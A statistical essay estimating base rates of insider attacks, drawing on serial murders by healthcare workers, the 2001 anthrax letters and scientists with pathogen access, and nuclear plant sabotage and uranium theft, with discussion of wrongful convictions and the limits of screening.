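In 1975 a practice in Todmorden dismissed Shipman for illicitly obtaining pethidine, an opioid, for his own use. After treatment for addiction, he joined a practice in Hyde, where he killed most of his victims.

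Charles Cullen, an American nurse, worked at nine hospitals and a nursing home in New Jersey and Pennsylvania over 16 years, ending in 2003. Several dismissed him or let him resign under suspicion, and others then hired him without learning why. Popular Science's *Killers in the ICU* (2009) reports that administrators at one hospital waited four more months, during which there were five more suspicious deaths, before they reported their fears about him. He pleaded guilty to killing 29 patients. The television network A&E puts the number he killed at 40 or more and says officials think it may be in the hundreds.

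Niels Högel, a German nurse, killed patients at hospitals in Oldenburg and Delmenhorst between 2000 and 2005. He caused cardiac arrests so he could impress colleagues by reviving the patients. Staff in Oldenburg noticed how often patients collapsed on his shifts, but the hospital let him leave with a good reference, and the Delmenhorst hospital hired him. Darik News' *Доживотен затвор за германски лекар, убил 15 свои пациенти* (2026) puts the number of murders in his 2019 conviction at 85. Associated Press' *Berlin court sentences a doctor to life for murdering 15 patients* (2026) gives 87, probably because it includes two murders he was convicted of in 2015.

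An employer that lets a suspect leave quietly doesn't record an incident, so if each hospital reported its own cases, most of the hospitals that employed Cullen would have reported none.

### A survey of prosecutions

In *Serial Murder by Healthcare Professionals* (2006), Yorker, Kizer and colleagues tried to collect every prosecution since 1970 of a health worker for serial murder of patients. They drew on court transcripts, toxicology evidence and epidemiological studies, and found 90 prosecutions in 20 countries, 36 of them in the United States. Courts had convicted 54 of the accused, and some of the other 36 were still awaiting trial.

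The Hospitalist's *Heinous Crimes* (2007) gives two death tolls from the survey. Courts had convicted 54 people of 317 murders, about six each, and 2,113 suspicious deaths were attributed to the same people, about 39 each. The lower figure is certainly too low, because prosecutors often charge only the deaths they can prove, as they did with Shipman. The higher figure includes deaths that nobody has proved to be murder.

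Nursing staff made up 86% of those prosecuted and physicians 12%. Nurses greatly outnumber doctors, so this doesn't show that nurses are more dangerous. In *Serial murders in health care settings*, Yorker says that 7% or 8% of nurses are male but 38% of the nurses who murdered patients were. If those percentages are right, a male nurse is seven or eight times as likely as a female nurse to appear in the survey. Colleagues may suspect men more readily, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, nearly all male nurses are harmless, and an employer who screened by sex would miss most of the murderers.

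A survey of prosecutions leaves out killers whom nobody suspected, those whose employers chose not to investigate and those whom prosecutors did not charge. It can also include innocent people. The number of prosecutions has since grown to more than 151, according to A&E, but the increase could reflect more murders, better detection or more false accusations. The survey also has no denominator, so it cannot yield a rate on its own.

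### The verdicts of 2025 and 2026

On 18 December 2025 a French court convicted Frédéric Péchier, an anaesthetist, of poisoning 30 patients at two clinics in Besançon between 2008 and 2017. Twelve of them died. Blick's *La justice refuse de libérer l'ex-anesthésiste Péchier* reports that the court found he had contaminated infusion bags to harm colleagues he was in conflict with, so a chart of deaths by doctor could have pointed to those colleagues. The court sentenced him to life in prison, with a minimum of 22 years.

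Péchier appealed, and his second trial is due to begin in Lyon in September 2027. French law presumes him innocent until then, as Lyon Capitale's *La cour d'appel de Lyon rejette la demande de mise en liberté* notes, although judges refused to release him in June 2026. For now, he belongs in the middle count. Boursorama's *L'anesthésiste Frédéric Péchier réclame sa mise en liberté* reports that he accepts someone was poisoning patients at one of the clinics but denies it was him. If he is right and the poisoner was another member of staff, the number of French offenders stays the same.

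In November 2025 a court in Aachen, Germany, convicted a nurse of ten murders and 27 attempted murders on a palliative ward in nearby Würselen between December 2023 and May 2024. He had sedated seriously ill patients because he wanted a quiet shift. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction on 24 November 2026, and it is now final, according to Presse Augsburg's *BGH bestätigt Urteil gegen Pfleger wegen Mordes an zehn Patienten*.

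The number of his victims may still rise a great deal. He had worked at the hospital since 2020, and in January 2026 prosecutors were looking into more than 100 earlier deaths. Volksstimme's *Ex-Pfleger könnte mehr als 100 Menschen getötet haben* quotes the senior prosecutor as cautioning that this was only an initial suspicion and might come to nothing. Investigators had exhumed 27 bodies and planned to exhume about 30 more. By August the number of suspected deaths had passed 120, according to n-tv's *Brachte Ex-Pfleger mehr als 120 weitere Patienten um?* (2026).

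In July 2026 a Berlin court gave a palliative care doctor a life sentence for murdering 15 patients between September 2021 and July 2024. He had confessed to 12 of the killings and said he had convinced himself that he was sparing patients suffering. The case began almost three years after the first of these murders, when his employer, a private care service, noticed an unusual number of deaths among his patients, a warning sign that nobody acted on in Shipman's case. Police first suspected him of four deaths, then examined 395, and Associated Press reports that prosecutors are still investigating 76.

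### When the court is wrong

Courts can also convict innocent people, as happened to Lucia de Berk, a nurse in The Hague. She came under suspicion in 2001 after a baby died unexpectedly. Her hospital searched its records for other incidents on her shifts and found many. At her trial, a statistician said an innocent nurse would have only a 1 in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents. The court sentenced her to life in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

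That number was badly wrong. Investigators were more likely to call an incident suspicious if they knew de Berk had been there, which biased the data against her. The calculation also multiplied together separate probabilities from three wards, a method that makes nurses look more suspicious the more wards they work on. A nurse with an average record, and so a probability of 1 in 2 on every ward, would score 1 in 8 after three wards and about 1 in 1,000 after ten. Statisticians later reworked the figures and got chances as high as 1 in 25. Medical experts also reviewed the deaths and found natural explanations, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

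Even a correct figure would have given the chance of such a coincidence if de Berk was innocent, when the judges needed the chance that she was innocent given the coincidence. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, link unsafe convictions of this kind to clusters of unusual events and to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A list of convictions compiled in 2006, when Yorker and colleagues published their survey, would reasonably have included de Berk.

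British lawyers and doctors are arguing over whether Lucy Letby is a similar case. Juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven more at the Countess of Chester Hospital between June 2015 and June 2016. She is serving 15 whole-life terms, and the Court of Appeal twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. The prosecution relied on medical experts, records showing that she was on duty when babies collapsed, and her handwritten notes. An international panel of doctors supporting her attributes the harm to natural causes and poor care. If the panel is right, there was no crime, whereas Péchier says only that the court convicted the wrong person.

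The panel's evidence is before the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal court. The Justice Gap's *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* (2026) quotes the commission as saying that it looks for a real possibility that the court would overturn a conviction, and does not decide guilt or innocence. The commission received a preliminary application in February 2025, and Letby's side kept sending material for the rest of the year.

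Other decisions about Letby in 2026 did not settle whether she is guilty. In January prosecutors declined to charge her over nine more children because the evidence did not meet their test. *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld* (Henrys, 2026) reports that an independent review reached the same conclusion about six of them. Those decisions do not affect her existing convictions. In September the chair of a public inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect the babies (CBS News, *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*, 2026), but she took the convictions as given.

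In November, Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions. According to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026), they cited reported clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert, and alleged failures to disclose information. The convictions stand for now, so the strict count includes her, but a careful analyst would also calculate the rate without her.

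### A rate for the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has usable staff numbers, and between 1990 and 2025 its courts convicted six clinicians of murdering at least two patients each: Shipman and the nurses Beverley Allitt, Benjamin Geen, Colin Norris, Victorino Chua and Letby.

This rate counts offenders rather than deaths. If the six convictions are right, these people killed about 270 patients, and Shipman killed about 250 of them. Treating each death as a separate event would give an interval of only about 12% either side of the rate. That interval would be too narrow, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events and murders by the same person are not independent. Excluding Shipman would also lower the rate of deaths by 93%, but the rate of offenders by only a sixth.

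Counting offenders also keeps disputes about individual victims out of the rate. The Würselen nurse is one offender whether he killed ten people or 130. The choice between counting events and counting offenders hardly matters for airliners, because a pilot who crashes deliberately dies in the crash, so the two numbers are the same. The deaths in a crash also happen before anyone can respond. A hospital can reduce the deaths per offender by noticing the killings sooner, which is a reason to record the death toll separately.

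Over these years, the number of practising doctors in the United Kingdom rose from around 90,000 to more than 200,000, and the number of nurses and midwives rose from about 500,000 to more than 600,000. An average of 700,000 clinicians over 36 years gives about 25 million clinician-years, an estimate that could be wrong by a fifth.

Six offenders in 25 million clinician-years is a rate of 0.24 per million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.5. The rates for doctors and nurses are similar, at about 0.2 and 0.25, though the figure for doctors is based on one offender, Shipman. The overall rate is close to the strict rate of 0.3 for airline pilots. This may be a coincidence, because the threshold for counting clinicians was two killings, while the pilots killed dozens of people.

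Geen, Norris and Letby have all taken their cases to the review commission. Excluding them would halve the count to three and the rate to 0.12, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.35. Undetected offenders could change the rate far more than wrongful convictions could.

### Offenders nobody has found

Smith argued against treating Shipman as unique. If Shipman could kill for decades before anyone caught him, nobody can confidently rule out that another doctor has done the same. Dividing the observed rate by the share of offenders found corrects for those who were missed.

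| Share of offenders found | Offenders implied | Rate per million clinician-years | 95% interval | A thousand people: one offender every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.5 | 4,200 years |
| Half | 12 | 0.48 | 0.18 to 1.0 | 2,100 years |
| One in ten | 60 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 5.2 | 420 years |

The share of these killings that is discovered is uncertain, because American estimates of the total differ widely. The criminologist Kenna Quinet, quoted in Popular Science, thinks that serial killers in health care murder 500 to 1,000 patients a year in the United States. A&E cites research that puts health-care killings at about 35 a year.

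Dividing each estimate by the survey's 39 suspicious deaths per convicted killer gives a number of offenders. Quinet's range implies 13 to 26 new killers a year. American prosecutors charged 36 people in the survey's 37 years, about one a year, which would be only 4% to 8% of those killers. The estimate of 35 deaths implies about one new killer a year, which would mean that prosecutors charge nearly all of them. The assumption that nine-tenths go undetected is therefore less extreme than it looks, since Quinet's figures imply an even larger share. But undetected killers may well have fewer victims than prosecuted ones, in which case both estimates would imply more offenders.

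Shipman's record suggests why killers with few victims might escape. He killed about 250 people before his arrest, so as a crude estimate, each killing had a 1 in 250 chance of exposing him. An equally careful doctor who killed 100 patients would have a 33% chance of being caught, and one who killed ten would have a 4% chance. This estimate rests on a single doctor, who often worked alone in patients' homes and signed the death certificates himself. A nurse on a busy ward has colleagues nearby and an audited drug cupboard, so the share of killers caught is probably higher in hospitals, though the Würselen investigation may yet show that a nurse killed for years in one.

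A cluster of deaths is a good reason for a hospital to test blood samples and count the drugs, but without evidence of that kind the nurse on duty is very probably innocent. Suppose that an innocent nurse has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being on duty for an alarming run of deaths. Among 550,000 British nurses, this would happen to about 55 innocent people a year. At the recorded rate, a new killer appears among those nurses about once every seven or eight years, so an innocent explanation is about 400 times as likely as murder. If nine-tenths of killers escape detection, it is still about 40 times as likely.

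## The 2001 anthrax letters and the scientists with access to pathogens

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI eventually traced the spores to a stock that several hundred people could have accessed. As with a cluster of deaths in a hospital, access made many people suspects, and nearly all of them were innocent.

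### How the investigation reached Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters were sent soon after the September 11 attacks, and the notes in the envelopes read like the work of Islamist terrorists. Investigators began to look at scientists because the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in vaccine research. In 2002 the Attorney General publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill was a virologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a $5.8 million settlement. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on his elimination as a suspect, so a list of insider attacks compiled in 2003 might well have named the wrong man.

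Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax at the same institute since 1980, had helped the FBI early in the investigation. Geneticists found a few rare variants among the spores in the letters. The FBI collected more than a thousand samples from laboratories that held the Ames strain. Tests for four of the variants found all four in only eight samples, and investigators traced those eight to one flask in Ivins's keeping.

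Many other people could have taken spores from the flask or from material that Ivins had shared with other researchers. According to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*, the FBI eliminated up to 419 people as suspects. Prosecutors singled out Ivins mainly because of his conduct. He had worked alone in the laboratory at night unusually often before the letters were posted, and could not explain why to the investigators' satisfaction. In 2002 he gave them a sample from the flask, and because the sample lacked the variants, they thought he was trying to mislead them. They also thought he had a motive, because his vaccine work was in trouble and an anthrax scare might rescue it.

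Ivins died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, soon after learning that prosecutors were seeking approval to charge him with five murders. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, but the evidence was never tested at trial.

### What the evidence can establish

The flask alone would have made Ivins one of about 420 suspects. If all of them were equally likely to be guilty at the start, then to make his guilt 95% probable, the remaining evidence would have to be about 8,000 times as likely if he was guilty as if he was innocent. The real requirement is lower, because he kept the flask and could use it more easily than most of the others. The case still depends heavily on the late nights, the misleading sample and how well the investigators ruled out everyone else. ProPublica describes the case as largely circumstantial, with the genetic link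 as the most direct evidence.

The genetic link is also weaker than prosecutors claimed. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes their statement that investigators had "conclusively determined" by 2007 which batch of spores was the source. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work and agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, but found that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with that batch being the source, but the same variants could have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI replied that science had been only one part of its case.

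The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Anthrax* (2014) that the genetic tests developed by the FBI's four contractors were generally valid. But the FBI had no overall framework for standardising the tests, so each contractor developed them differently, and one skipped a key check. *FBI's anthrax investigation was flawed* (2014) notes that the GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

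Many of Ivins's former colleagues at Fort Detrick have joined the debate over whether he could have done it. One of them, the microbiologist Henry Heine, told the National Research Council's committee in 2010 that Ivins could not have done the necessary work without others noticing. Colleagues knew the laboratory's routines better than the FBI did, so their objection deserves some weight. But they also knew and liked Ivins, which may have made them less likely to suspect him, just as the doctors who countersigned Shipman's cremation forms trusted Shipman.

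Ivins's guilt matters less to the base rate than it might seem from this dispute. If he was innocent but another scientist with authorised access sent the letters, the attack still counts as an insider attack. It doesn't count only if the sender had no such access, for instance because he stole the spores or got them from a laboratory where he no longer worked. Doubts about whether the flask was the source therefore affect the rate more than doubts about Ivins, because if the spores came from the flask, the sender was probably an insider.

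The letters belong in the middle count, which leaves the strict count for pathogen scientists at zero. The Justice Department is an official body, but it was also the prosecutor, and its conclusion was never tested at trial.

### The warning signs in Ivins's past

Ivins's psychiatric history became public in 2011. The chief judge of the federal court in Washington had ordered a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study his medical records and recommend ways to prevent similar attacks. According to CBS News, the panel found that Ivins had a long history of mental illness when the Army's institute hired him in 1980. If officials had known about it, they would have refused him a secret-level clearance, and he would never have had access to anthrax.

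About a year before he was hired, Ivins had shown a psychiatrist a dangerous side of himself. Background investigators could have learned of this, because he later gave her name on disclosure forms, but they never interviewed her or read her records. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and withdrew his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. It did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009.

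According to Lawfare, the panel also concluded that only Ivins's involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting. He was committed in July 2008, when he knew he was the main suspect in a capital case. The episode is good evidence that he was dangerous by then, but weaker evidence of what he did in 2001, because years of investigation could also have driven an innocent man to make threats.

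The panel members also worked in hindsight, starting with a man the government had named as a murderer and looking back for warning signs. They did not compare him with other scientists who had similar histories and harmed nobody. They offered no profile for finding the next bioterrorist, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of them believed that such a profile exists.

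### How many people have access

Since 2003, the Federal Select Agent Program has regulated American laboratories that hold *select agents*, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins listed by the government. A 2002 law bars laboratories from giving anyone access to them without government approval (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*, 2005). The programme's annual reports give some of the numbers needed for the denominator of a misuse rate.

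| Year | Approvals granted during the year | People with approval at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,426 | |
| 2016 | 3,982 | |
| 2021 | 4,057 | 8,367 |
| 2023 | 2,796 | 8,599 |
| 2024 | 4,210 | 8,902 |

Person-years have to be calculated from the last column because the approvals granted each year include renewals. Adding those up would count some people repeatedly and miss others whose earlier approval was still valid. The yearly approvals can still help fill the gaps. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, the number of people with approval averaged about 2.3 times the yearly approvals. If the same ratio held in 2015 and 2016, nearly 10,000 people had access then.

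That estimate is plausible because 291 organisations were registered at the end of 2015, compared with 230 at the end of 2024. An average of 10,000 people over the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 gives 220,000 person-years. This total could be wrong by a quarter or more because the figure for the programme's early years is a guess.

Not all of these people could cause mass casualties, because the list includes pathogens that attack only crops or livestock. Just over half of the registered organisations hold *Tier 1* agents, which regulators consider the most likely to be deliberately misused to cause mass casualties. The programme does not report how many individuals have access to them. If half of the people counted here do, every rate below would double.

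The programme reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the general public since 2003. In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses of material. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the programme attributed the other eight reports to record-keeping problems.

### One event or none

With no recorded cases of deliberate misuse in 220,000 person-years, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 14 cases per million person-years. This period begins after the letters, so these person-years cannot be used to calculate a rate that includes them.

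Nobody kept a national count of people with access before the programme began. Starting the count in 1980, as for airline pilots, adds 23 years. If an average of 5,000 people had access each year, those years add 115,000 person-years and bring the total to 335,000. With 2,000 people the total would be 266,000, and with 10,000 it would be 450,000. Choosing among these numbers of people changes the rate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having at most one event.

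| Who sent the letters | Period | Events | Rate per million person-years | 95% interval | With half an event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider | 1980–2024 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.08 to 17 | 4.5 |
| An outsider | 1980–2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 11 | 1.5 |
| Either | 2003–2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 17 | 2.3 |

Attributing the letters to an insider triples the best guess for the rate, from 1.5 to 4.5, but raises the upper end of the interval by only about half, from 11 to 17. Someone who thinks an insider was 80% likely to be responsible can give the higher estimate 80% of the weight and the lower one 20%, which produces 3.9. A planner who mainly wants to know how high the rate could be has little reason to wait for historians to settle the case.

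If an insider was responsible, a planner with a thousand such scientists should expect one attack every 335 years, with an interval from 60 to about 13,000 years. This rate is five times the middle rate for airline pilots, but it does not show that microbiologists are more dangerous, because even at the pilots' rate there would be an 18% chance of at least one event in 335,000 person-years. The comparison is also biased against microbiologists, since researchers study this profession largely because of the letters. The denominator leaves out scientists in every other country, and including countries with no known attack would lower the rate.

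Narrowing the reference class to the roughly 420 people who had access to the flask or its contents makes the problem worse. If one of them sent the letters, the rate in that group was one in 420. But the FBI identified the group by working backwards from the attack, so it was certain to include the attacker if the flask was the source. A planner therefore cannot apply that rate to another laboratory, just as an airline could not estimate its own risk from Germanwings pilots alone.

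The count of insider attacks depends more on the severity threshold than on who sent the letters. The letters killed five people, so a threshold of 20 deaths gives a count of zero even if an insider sent them. The record therefore contains no large insider attack with a pathogen, and modellers who want a rate for an engineered pandemic need other evidence.

### Smaller crimes by laboratory and medical staff

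W. Seth Carus, a biological weapons specialist at the National Defense University in Washington, compiled *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a history of the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. Several of the perpetrators worked in laboratories or hospitals.

The closest parallel to the letters is the case of Diane Thompson, a technician at a Dallas hospital laboratory who deliberately infected colleagues in 1996 with dysentery bacteria from the laboratory's own stock. Twelve people fell ill, but nobody died, and a court sent her to prison. Dysentery bacteria are not on the select agent list, so the denominator above does not include her. Her case belongs in a rate for hospital laboratory workers in general. The United States has roughly 300,000 of them at any time, so one such crime in 20 years would be a rate of about 0.17 per million person-years.

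In Japan, Mitsuru Suzuki, a doctor and bacteriologist, infected colleagues, patients and others with typhoid and dysentery in the mid-1960s. A trial court acquitted him, but an appeal court convicted him in 1976. His case is closer in severity to the anthrax letters than Thompson's, because he had dozens of victims and some accounts link him to four deaths, though no court convicted him of killing anyone. He would belong in a worldwide count of pathogen workers who carried out attacks, if it included non-fatal ones, but that count would also need a worldwide denominator.

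Two other American cases involve HIV. Brian Stewart, who drew blood for a living, infected his baby son in 1992, and Richard Schmidt, a Louisiana doctor, infected a former lover in 1994. Both used their jobs to get infected blood, but each tried to murder one person he knew, with material that could not have caused an epidemic or killed a crowd. Counting these cases with the letters would raise the rate without helping planners assess the risk of mass killing.

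People catch dysentery and typhoid naturally, so a small outbreak among hospital staff does not normally lead to a police inquiry. The anthrax letters were unmistakably an attack because the sender enclosed threatening notes. Carus's list is probably much less complete for attackers who wanted to go unnoticed.

### Screening the scientists

The FBI's case against Ivins led to calls for stricter screening. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts who advise the US government, considered whether to require a *personnel reliability programme* for everyone with access to select agents. Such programmes, which began in nuclear and chemical weapons work, can include psychological, lie detector and drug tests, credit checks, and continuous monitoring by supervisors.

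NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against a national personnel reliability programme. The board found little evidence that the extra tests could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought malevolent intent extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect. It worried that intrusive checks would drive good scientists away from research on vaccines and treatments. It also thought inventories offered less protection than in nuclear work, because microbes multiply and most select agents also occur in nature.

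The low base rate supports their scepticism. Suppose a test catches 80% of those who will go on to misuse a pathogen and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 9,000 scientists, it would flag about 450. At a rate of 3 attackers per million person-years, the expected number of attackers among them over three years is about 0.08, so the test would flag roughly 7,000 innocent people for every attacker it caught. No laboratory could dismiss everyone the test flagged, but it might reasonably look more closely at some of them.

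Two of the board's other arguments are weaker. The board judged that the insider risk was "likely quite small based on history", but the FBI had not briefed it on what the investigation had found about screening, and the psychiatrists' findings about Ivins came two years later. The board also saw it as a reassuring sign that fewer than 1% of applicants failed the FBI's check, reasoning that institutions were already weeding out unsuitable people. But the check covered only a short list of legal facts, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. Seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily was not on the list, so the psychiatric history that alarmed the panel in 2011 would not by itself have barred Ivins.

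The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that checks made before someone starts work have limits, since people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed their screening. The NSABB preferred to encourage staff to watch for changes in one another and report concerns. That might have helped with Ivins, whose condition worsened while he had access, but it depends on junior staff being willing to report senior ones.

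Everyone with access to select agents must still pass the FBI's records check, now every three years instead of every five. In 2024 the check identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, seven because of their immigration status and six because of serious convictions. Since 2013, laboratories with Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous ones, have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep monitoring it afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. These requirements include some features of a reliability programme, but the government has not imposed a single national one, and each laboratory designs its own assessment.

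The clean record since 2003 is only weak evidence that these controls work. If an insider sent the letters and the true rate of misuse never changed, a single event would still have had about a one-in-three chance of falling before 2003, because those years contain about a third of the exposure.

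## Nuclear plants and weapons: sabotage without a mass-casualty event

No worker at a nuclear power plant is publicly known to have deliberately caused a release of radiation that killed large numbers of people. American pathogen laboratories have a similar record since 2003, but the nuclear record is much longer and includes insiders who damaged plants or stole from them without killing anyone.

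### Koeberg, 1982

In 1978 Rodney Wilkinson, a university drop-out, was living in a commune near Koeberg, a nuclear power station under construction north of Cape Town. The commune ran out of money, so he took a job on the site. According to *The incidental ‘terrorist’*, a post on a military history blog, he worked there for nearly two years and stole a set of building plans because his girlfriend, Heather Gray, urged him to. Both opposed apartheid, and they decided to offer the plans to the banned African National Congress (ANC).

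The ANC asked Wilkinson to carry out the attack himself. In December 1982, while working at the site, he planted four bombs and escaped by bicycle. *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995) first reported the story, from the couple's own account. A later retelling in the Mail & Guardian adds that he set the timers for when nobody would be there and had farewell drinks with colleagues before he left. The explosions injured nobody. The ANC claimed responsibility. Its reasons included proving that it could operate inside the country and warning off foreign investors, according to South African History Online's *ANC attacks Koeberg nuclear power station*.

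Davis (2020), in *The man who blew up Koeberg*, puts the damage at $519 million. Other accounts give the same number in rand, then worth about a dollar each. The attack released no radiation because the reactors had not started operating, and nuclear fuel becomes intensely radioactive only after it has been used. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (2015), a journal article on the attack, notes that a fully operating Koeberg could have spread radioactive material over a large populated area. Wilkinson took care not to kill anyone, so he might well have refused to attack a running reactor.

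Unlike the Air Botswana captain, Wilkinson still had permission to be where he was, so he counts as an insider. One of the planners told the Center for Public Integrity that Wilkinson's inside knowledge was one reason the attack succeeded (*South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*). But the case falls below any severity threshold based on deaths. It also falls outside the usual measure of exposure, reactor-years, because the reactor had not started up.

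### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014 the steam turbine at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp, lost its lubricating oil and was severely damaged. Belgium's nuclear regulator said the loss probably resulted from "voluntary manual intervention", according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*. The regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. The Belgian broadcaster BRF explains that the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The steam that drives it circulates separately from the water that cools the reactor core, so damage to the turbine does not in itself release radioactive material.

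Electrabel, the operator, said no outsiders had entered the plant but would not say whether an employee could have sabotaged it, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). The saboteur was therefore probably an employee or a contractor. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that investigators were focusing on terrorism, but they never established a motive. More than five years later, prosecutors published a composite portrait of a suspect. The investigation has since closed without charges, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*.

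Early reports estimated the cost of repairs at €30 million, but The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* later put it at more than €100 million. Electrabel also stood to lose about €40 million a month in income. Electrabel's *Doel 4* dates the restart to 19 December 2014, four and a half months after the sabotage, which implies about €180 million in lost income.

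Doel 4 would belong in the middle count if the threshold were expensive damage, because the evidence for an insider is strong but nobody has identified one. The saboteur may therefore have kept his job and access, unlike a pilot who dies in a deliberate crash.

### Leonid Smirnov and stolen uranium

Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years at the Luch Production Association, a nuclear facility in Podolsk, near Moscow. Over several months in 1992, he stole about 1.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium in small amounts. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes this as one of the first well-documented thefts of material usable in a nuclear weapon.

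Smirnov's motive was money. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, said in the 2014 panel discussion *Al Qaeda and the Bomb* (Sagan, Hegghammer and colleagues) that the rouble was collapsing and Smirnov's salary was not keeping up. Most of the thieves in the cases Bunn had studied were similar opportunists, who stole material and then looked for a buyer.

A theft of this kind kills nobody unless someone else acquires enough material and builds a weapon. The theft rate therefore measures how often insiders make a nuclear attack easier, not how often they carry one out. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of material, potentially enough for a bomb, but the Russian security service said it had stopped them.

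The number of thefts is also uncertain. Bunn knew of about 20 confirmed seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium, none clearly connected to terrorists. In all but a few of those cases, nobody had noticed the loss until the material turned up. If facilities usually miss thefts, the seizures give only a minimum count, and they don't show how much stolen material the police never found.

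### How often terrorists have used nuclear insiders

Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Dæhli, two Norwegian terrorism researchers, looked for plots in which terrorists had recruited or placed someone inside a nuclear facility. At the 2014 panel, Hegghammer reported that they had found only one confirmed serious attack, in South Africa in 1982, among more than 100,000 terrorist incidents over several decades, and thought there might be a handful of others at most. They also searched jihadist and far-right writings for discussion of the tactic, and found mentions of insiders but no detailed manuals on using them at nuclear sites.

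Hegghammer and Dæhli suggest that terrorists consider recruiting insiders too difficult to attempt. A group under surveillance would struggle to place one of its members in a plant or approach someone who already works there. Recruitment is easier if an employee contacts the group, but terrorists cannot count on that. Koeberg fits this explanation because Wilkinson and Gray approached the ANC.

In the survey, one terrorist incident in 100,000 involved a nuclear insider. Most terrorists never go near a nuclear plant, so this low share doesn't show that insider attacks on plants are rare. A plant manager needs the number of attacks per reactor-year or per employee, including attacks by saboteurs with no connection to terrorism, whom the survey leaves out.

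The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) lists failed attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to hire Russian nuclear scientists in the 1990s, and alleged attempts by al-Qaeda to recruit insiders. These cases suggest that there have been few attacks at least partly because insiders are hard to recruit. In that case, attacks could become more common if more employees came to sympathise with terrorists after being hired, which Hegghammer thought online propaganda was making more likely.

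### Why organisations overlook insiders

Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan collected failures from nuclear facilities, armies, intelligence agencies, banks and other organisations, and drew ten lessons, several of them about misplaced trust. Organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere, and managers tend to trust people they like. In 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, refused to move Sikh bodyguards away from her house after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Two of the bodyguards, including a personal favourite of hers, killed her.

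Background checks can strengthen this misplaced trust. They examine a person's past, but a reliable employee may later run into debt, as Smirnov did, or change his political views. Criminals can also coerce someone who has no wish to do harm.

Colleagues often notice warning signs but have reasons not to report them. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, he had openly defended suicide bombers for years. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and his superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base. All his formal evaluations were positive. The hospitals that let Charles Cullen leave quietly had much the same incentive.

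Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, but not to the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. He was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, but Bunn and Sagan mention no attempt by him to damage a plant.

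Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which the behaviour of 97% of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Like the psychiatrists who reviewed Ivins's records, the researchers started with people who had already done harm, so the figure does not measure how well worrying behaviour predicts sabotage.
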